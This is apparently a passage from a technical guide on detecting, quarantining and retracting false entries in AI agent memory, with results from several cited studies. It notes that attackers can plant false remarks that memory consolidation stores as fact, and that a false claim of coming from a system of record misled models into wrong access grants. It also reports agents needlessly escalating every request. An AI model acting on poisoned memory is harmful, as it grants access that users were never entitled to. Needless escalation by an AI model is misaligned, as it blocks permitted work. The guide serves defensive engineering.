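Liu and Zhao describe how a test that is too small can mislead. They required all four of their labels, including "contradicted", to appear in a pilot with 102 judgements. In the main study, only 0.71 per cent of judgements were "contradicted". At that rate, a pilot of 102 would contain none about half the time, even if the method worked perfectly. They would have needed about 420 judgements to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one.

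A threshold should be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it. Liu and Zhao set the Qwen verifier's threshold on all conversations but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each conversation. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* found that a threshold set on the probe's training episodes did not transfer to new ones. For a memory monitor, all entries with the same root should be in either the tuning set or the test set, because testing on a restatement of a fabrication seen during tuning doesn't show whether the threshold works on new fabrications.

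Some verifiers leave little room to adjust the alert threshold. Gemma's scores were almost all close to yes or no, so Liu and Zhao used its yes-or-no verdict and tuned the threshold only for Qwen, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent. A builder who needs to trade false alarms against misses should check how a verifier's scores are spread before choosing it.

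## Responding to an alert

An alert about entry 1 doesn't prove the backup time is wrong. Most alerts may be about correct entries, so the first response should do little damage if the entry is true. The table lists five responses, ordered roughly by the effort and disruption they involve.

| Response | What it does | When it fits | Cost if the entry is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Marks the entry as unconfirmed but leaves it in use | Little depends on the entry | Some needless questions to people |
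| Second source | Looks for independent evidence | A suitable source exists | The lookup |
| Hold | Stops one action until someone settles the question | A serious action depends on the entry | A delay |
| Quarantine | Keeps the entry but stops loading it | Many tasks use the entry and the check will take time | Tasks lose a fact they need |
| Retraction | Takes the entry and everything that rests on it out of service | Evidence contradicts the entry, or a thorough search finds no source | Lost knowledge and repair work |

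The cost rule determines whether to intervene. If intervention is justified, the best choice is usually the lowest-cost response that prevents the loss, though a serious action may need several responses at once.

### Labels and distrust instructions

A label is useful only if the agent heeds it. *Manufactured Confidence*, a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, tested this with an agent that controls access to resources. The agent compares a user's clearance (viewer, editor, admin or owner, in rising order) with the level a resource requires, then grants, denies or escalates the request.

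The study's main case involves no attacker. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions in passing that Alice is an admin. Alice later becomes a viewer. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, extracted facts from the conversations and stored them, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 16 requests per product and condition. When the conversation included Alice's role change, both products stored it and the agent made no wrong grants. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products stored, without qualification, that Alice had been promoted to admin. The agent then wrongly granted 69 per cent of requests with Mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem.

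The stored statement was out of date rather than fabricated, but nothing in its wording showed that it needed checking. Kwon describes the original remarks as hedged and blames consolidation for removing the doubt. However, the sample remarks in the paper are just casual, with no "probably" or "I think", so the products may have had little doubt to remove. In a smaller but clearer test, a third product, Zep, stored rumours as flat facts for 11 of 12 people, but never did so when the remark contained "probably". An attacker can exploit the same rewriting by planting a false remark.

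To test labels, Kwon gave five models a false clearance in three forms: stated as plain fact, labeled as unverified, and accompanied by an instruction to distrust it. A second test used a correct clearance, so any escalation was unnecessary. The table shows percentages of requests.

| Model | Wrong grants, plain fact | Wrong grants, label | Wrong grants, distrust | Needless escalations, label | Needless escalations, distrust |
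|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 18 | 0 | 42 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 33 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77 | 71 | 0 | 19 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77 | 77 | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The label helped the two Claude models most, but it also made them escalate many requests they could have decided. With GPT-4o mini, it prevented no wrong grants and still caused needless escalations. The distrust instruction told the agents to escalate any decision that depended on the flagged fact. Every decision did, so the agents escalated everything and made no wrong grants. If a builder wants to stop all such decisions, a hold in the runtime is more dependable than an instruction to the model.

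Rewording the claim can work better than attaching a label. In a related test, the models wrongly granted 81 per cent of requests when the memory stated flatly that Alice was an admin, and between 0 and 40 per cent when it said she was "probably" one. But using "reportedly" instead left the rate at 81 per cent for four of the five models. A false statement that the clearance came from the system of record also left it at 81 per cent, so the runtime shouldn't rely on the model to judge an entry's source from its text.

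Kwon also changed the consolidation instructions to keep any doubt the speaker had expressed. Wrong grants based on hedged hearsay fell from 45 to 10 per cent, and the agent still acted on confident statements. This would not have helped with entry 1, which never contained any doubt. The runtime would have to reword that entry, perhaps as "the backup may end at 02:00, but nobody has checked the job log".

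These are small, constructed tasks by a single author, and three of the five models date from 2024. Current models may respond better to labels, since GPT-5.4, tested in one of the later experiments, completely discounted claims marked "probably" and almost completely discounted hearsay. A builder should measure a label's effect on the agent that will read it, using both correct and false entries.

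### Checking a second source

*Manufactured Confidence* found that a directory of clearances independent of the agent's memory was a better remedy. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B) were told to check the memory against the directory. All three made the correct decision every time, with no wrong grants or escalations. They followed the directory even when the memory stated the false clearance as plain fact.

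The directory was always correct by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second source is out of date or based on the agent's own notes. Even so, a lookup is the only response here that can both confirm a true entry and reveal a false one.

The runtime can do many of these lookups without human help. It needs a list of suitable sources for each kind of claim, such as job logs for when a job finished and a directory for permissions. If the source supports the entry, the runtime closes the alert. If the source contradicts the entry, the entry is retracted. If the lookup is inconclusive, the next step depends on what the agent is about to do with the entry.

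### Holding an action

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that blocks irreversible tool calls, such as refunds and emails, while another write is still awaiting validation. The agent receives the reason for the block and can fix the problem before retrying. In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only one of nine systems that allowed no wrong refunds with any of the five models tested.

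However, its validation would probably not stop the backup agent. A new entry passes the evidence check if the writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6. No older entry contradicts 02:00. The strictest version of the gate requires memory to contain at least one fully validated entry, but that entry need not be related to the action. A hold for fabrications should depend on the trigger value, which here leads back to entry 1.

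Every hold also needs a default for when nobody answers in time. A routine restart can wait until the next night. If the agent is renewing a certificate that expires at midnight, doing nothing could cause the outage the hold was supposed to prevent, so the runtime should contact a second person well before then.

### Quarantine and AWS's session rule

Quarantine removes an entry from use but keeps its text and links, so a reviewer can restore it. It suits an entry that many tasks use, where holding each action separately would be impractical. A false alarm is harmful if those tasks need the entry, since Liu and Zhao found that removing a needed valid memory raised the failure rate by more than 90 percentage points.

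Amazon Web Services recommends a much wider response in *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, which is written for developers who build agents on its cloud services. When a monitor detects a hallucination, the system should flag every memory entry the agent wrote in the current session, and other agents should not use those entries until someone has validated them again. The system should also broadcast the detection so that other agents can discard context that may be corrupted.

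A session rule makes sense when one faulty step produces several entries. For example, it would have caught all the false rows the home-built agent stored about Claude Mythos. It also works when the log has no parent links.

The number of entries to validate rises quickly if the detector raises many false alarms. Suppose that each session writes 20 entries and that the monitor uses the Gemma check on the store with 2 per cent fabrications. The check flags 6.8 per cent of entries. If the alerts occur independently, 76 per cent of sessions contain at least one, and the session rule sends about 7,600 of the 10,000 entries for validation instead of only the 680 flagged. About 2.2 per cent of those 7,600 would be fabrications, hardly more than the 2 per cent in the whole store.

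The rule can also miss the relevant entries. When the restart triggers an alert in task 6, all three entries that give 02:00 come from earlier sessions. Parent links identify those entries directly and leave unrelated ones alone.

Discarding context is harder to undo than flagging an entry. An agent that has discarded sound context must repeat work or continue without it, and AWS doesn't mention an all-clear message. A narrower procedure would use the recall log to find the agents that loaded the suspect entry, ask them to pause only the actions that depend on it, and tell them the result of the check. The AWS memory service does limit the damage from mistakes by marking outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them.

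### Retracting an entry and what derives from it

*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) measured how much influence bad sources keep after a clean-up deletes only the facts taken directly from them. Claude Sonnet built a knowledge graph, a store of facts linked by the things they mention, from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers. Journals had since retracted 61 of the papers. For 32.2 per cent of test queries, the top ten results included something the model would not have produced without the retracted papers. Deleting the facts taken directly from those papers lowered the share only to 28.0 per cent, because summaries and inferred links remained.

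To decide what else should go, Choudhary had the model record one or more sets of evidence for each item when it created the item. Each set is supposed to be sufficient by itself. If item a has the evidence sets S₁ to Sₘ and D contains everything retracted, then

a stays ⇔ Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for at least one i

In the backup example, the end time in entry 3 has only one supporting set, which contains entry 1, so removing entry 1 also removes the end time. If the agent had also found 02:00 in the job log, that log line would form a second supporting set, and the end time would stay after entry 1 was removed.

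The sets the model reports can be wrong, so Choudhary checked them by asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the remaining evidence. When a whole summary had one shared list of sets, the list was wrong about two thirds of the time, almost always because it led to keeping something that should have been removed. In ten further trials with randomly chosen retractions, the error rate was 41 per cent. Separate lists for each sentence matched the check in every case after the real retractions, and in 88 per cent of cases after a different kind of deletion. With separate lists, the clean-up could also keep 33 of 35 affected summaries by removing only the unsupported sentences.

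This check works less well for fabrications. It measures whether the model would still reach a conclusion, and a model that made up 02:00 may make it up again all five times. A reviewer should check whether the remaining evidence supports the sentence.

One simpler approach, deleting everything connected with the retracted papers, removed all the contamination but lost up to 1.6 percentage points of the results that a perfect clean-up would have returned. Another, rebuilding the graph and comparing it with the old one, doesn't show what a retraction affects, because two builds from the same abstracts differed in 29,475 items, whereas leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

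The order of the repair steps also matters. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws an entry and everything derived from it, then rebuilds what it can and restores only the items that pass validation. Without the initial withdrawal, the process took about half as long, but agents could still read every affected item during the repair. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of affected items available even after an update.

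On ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, the method restored 22.4 per cent of the repairable items after a deletion and 45.1 per cent after a correction, so finding the true value before rebuilding seems worthwhile. These results assume complete parent links. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the links at random, 17.7 per cent of affected items stayed in use. Removing 5 per cent left 61.8 per cent in use.

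Many memory stores don't record which entries derive from which. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most provenance work logs events but doesn't record these links. Another survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), describes how to reliably remove derived claims as an open question.

Searching for similar text is a poor substitute for following dependency links. An entry stating that the weekly backup ends at 02:00 looks almost the same as entry 1 but may come from a real log. *PACMI* follows the links and leaves similar but independent entries active. It marks a dependent claim as needing verification instead of deleting it, and keeps replaced text as history. People supplied the links in its tests, so they don't show whether an agent can record links correctly.

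### Restoring an earlier memory state

Cui and colleagues designed MemTxn, the system with the word-order check on new writes, to repair damage to the store as well. Before an update, it saves a map of which version of each entry is active. If the update goes wrong, MemTxn restores the whole map, marks the displaced versions as rolled back and reopens the database to check the result.

Tests of MemTxn used 68 conversation histories with four kinds of fault, such as an update that changed only some of the records it should have. In the hardest setting, with 64 active entries and 16 affected ones, MemTxn had no failures in 272 runs. It matched a comparison system that was told exactly which records the fault had changed. A method that restored a single entry failed in all 136 runs involving two of the fault types.

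MemTxn is useful after a failed write or a faulty consolidation job. But recovery begins only when another program detects the problem, and the restored state can still contain false entries. The tests also didn't cover repeated faults or several updates at once.

For entry 1, restoring the memory to its state before the first note would remove the fabrication, but also three weeks of sound entries. *ChronoMem* (2026) has the same problem because it returns an agent's entire memory to an earlier snapshot. A version history for each entry makes it possible to restore one entry without changing the others. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that saves an unchangeable version whenever an entry changes, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that the audit log shows which agent and session a memory came from. A version history would help if a consolidation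 step had overwritten a correct backup time, but entry 1 has no correct version to restore.

### Retraction in the backup example

Suppose the runtime does not check trigger values, and the agent has already scheduled the restart when a reviewer opens the ticket about entry 1 at 22:00. The reviewer should first suspend the restart in the scheduler, because changing the memory won't cancel a job outside it. The reviewer should then quarantine entries 1, 2 and 3 and follow the parent links to anything else that depends on them.

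The reviewer then opens the job log. Suppose it shows that the backup ended between 02:25 and 02:40 every night last month. The claim is then false, and a restart at 02:15 would have interrupted the backup.

| Item | What the reviewer finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | A false end time in a longer note | Retract the sentence and keep the rest of the note |
| Entries 2 and 3 | The same time among other details | Remove the sentence, then return the summaries to use |
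| Scheduled restart | A time calculated from 02:00 | Cancel it and schedule one that waits for the backup to finish |
| Record of the scheduling call | An accurate account of what the agent did | Keep it, with a note that the reason was false |
| Any summary of task 6 | A possible hint that the backup is over by 02:15 | Quarantine it until someone has checked it |

The agent can then write a new entry stating when the backup ended last month, with the job log as evidence. Triggering the restart when the backup job reports success is safer than scheduling it for a new fixed time, because the restart then doesn't depend on that entry staying accurate.

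The recall log also shows what else the false time may have affected. If the agent had given it to a user, for instance, someone would need to send the user a correction.

If the reviewer opens the ticket after 02:15, retraction can't undo the restart. Someone has to check whether the backup is complete and run it again if necessary. MemTX (Li et al.) makes a similar distinction, assigning a compensating step to reversible actions and recording irreversible ones as damage already done.

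### Stopping the agent from writing the claim again

Retracting the false entry does not remove its cause. The maintenance note still has a space for an end time, so the model may fill it with 02:00 again after the next task. The builder can allow "unknown" as an answer or have the runtime copy the time from the job log. The builder can then test the change by replaying the old maintenance session with no end time in the evidence.

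Old copies can also bring the claim back. A consolidation job that rereads the transcript of task 1 will find the original note, and an agent that loaded entry 1 before the retraction still has it in its context. The runtime should exclude the retracted sentence from later consolidation and either restart the affected sessions or give them the correction.

The runtime also needs its own list of retracted claims, which the model cannot edit. Each record should contain the claim's subject and value, the reason for the retraction and the evidence. If the retracted claim is that the backup ends at 02:00 and the agent later writes that "backups are finished by 2 a.m.", the runtime should recognise the claim and quarantine the new entry unless it cites a new observation. The runtime should not ban the value permanently, because an administrator might later move the backup so that it does end at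 02:00.

The list of retracted claims has to apply across tasks. In one group of MemTX tests, the system correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent tried again in a new transaction and the system no longer recognised the write as late. With three of the five models, none of the nine systems kept these writes out. In another group, the agent copied private information into a summary without naming the source, and every system failed every case. The list can catch a restatement even when its parent link is missing, if the runtime matches subjects and values as well as ids.

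Finally, the agent's memory needs the correct end time, because the model may guess again if the store contains nothing about it. An entry with the time from the job log is safer than one stating that the backup does not end at 02:00, because a later summary could drop the "not". The reviewer should remove the false time from both summaries before adding the correct entry. Otherwise, leftover copies could push the correct entry out of the search results, as they did in the Memory Echo experiments.
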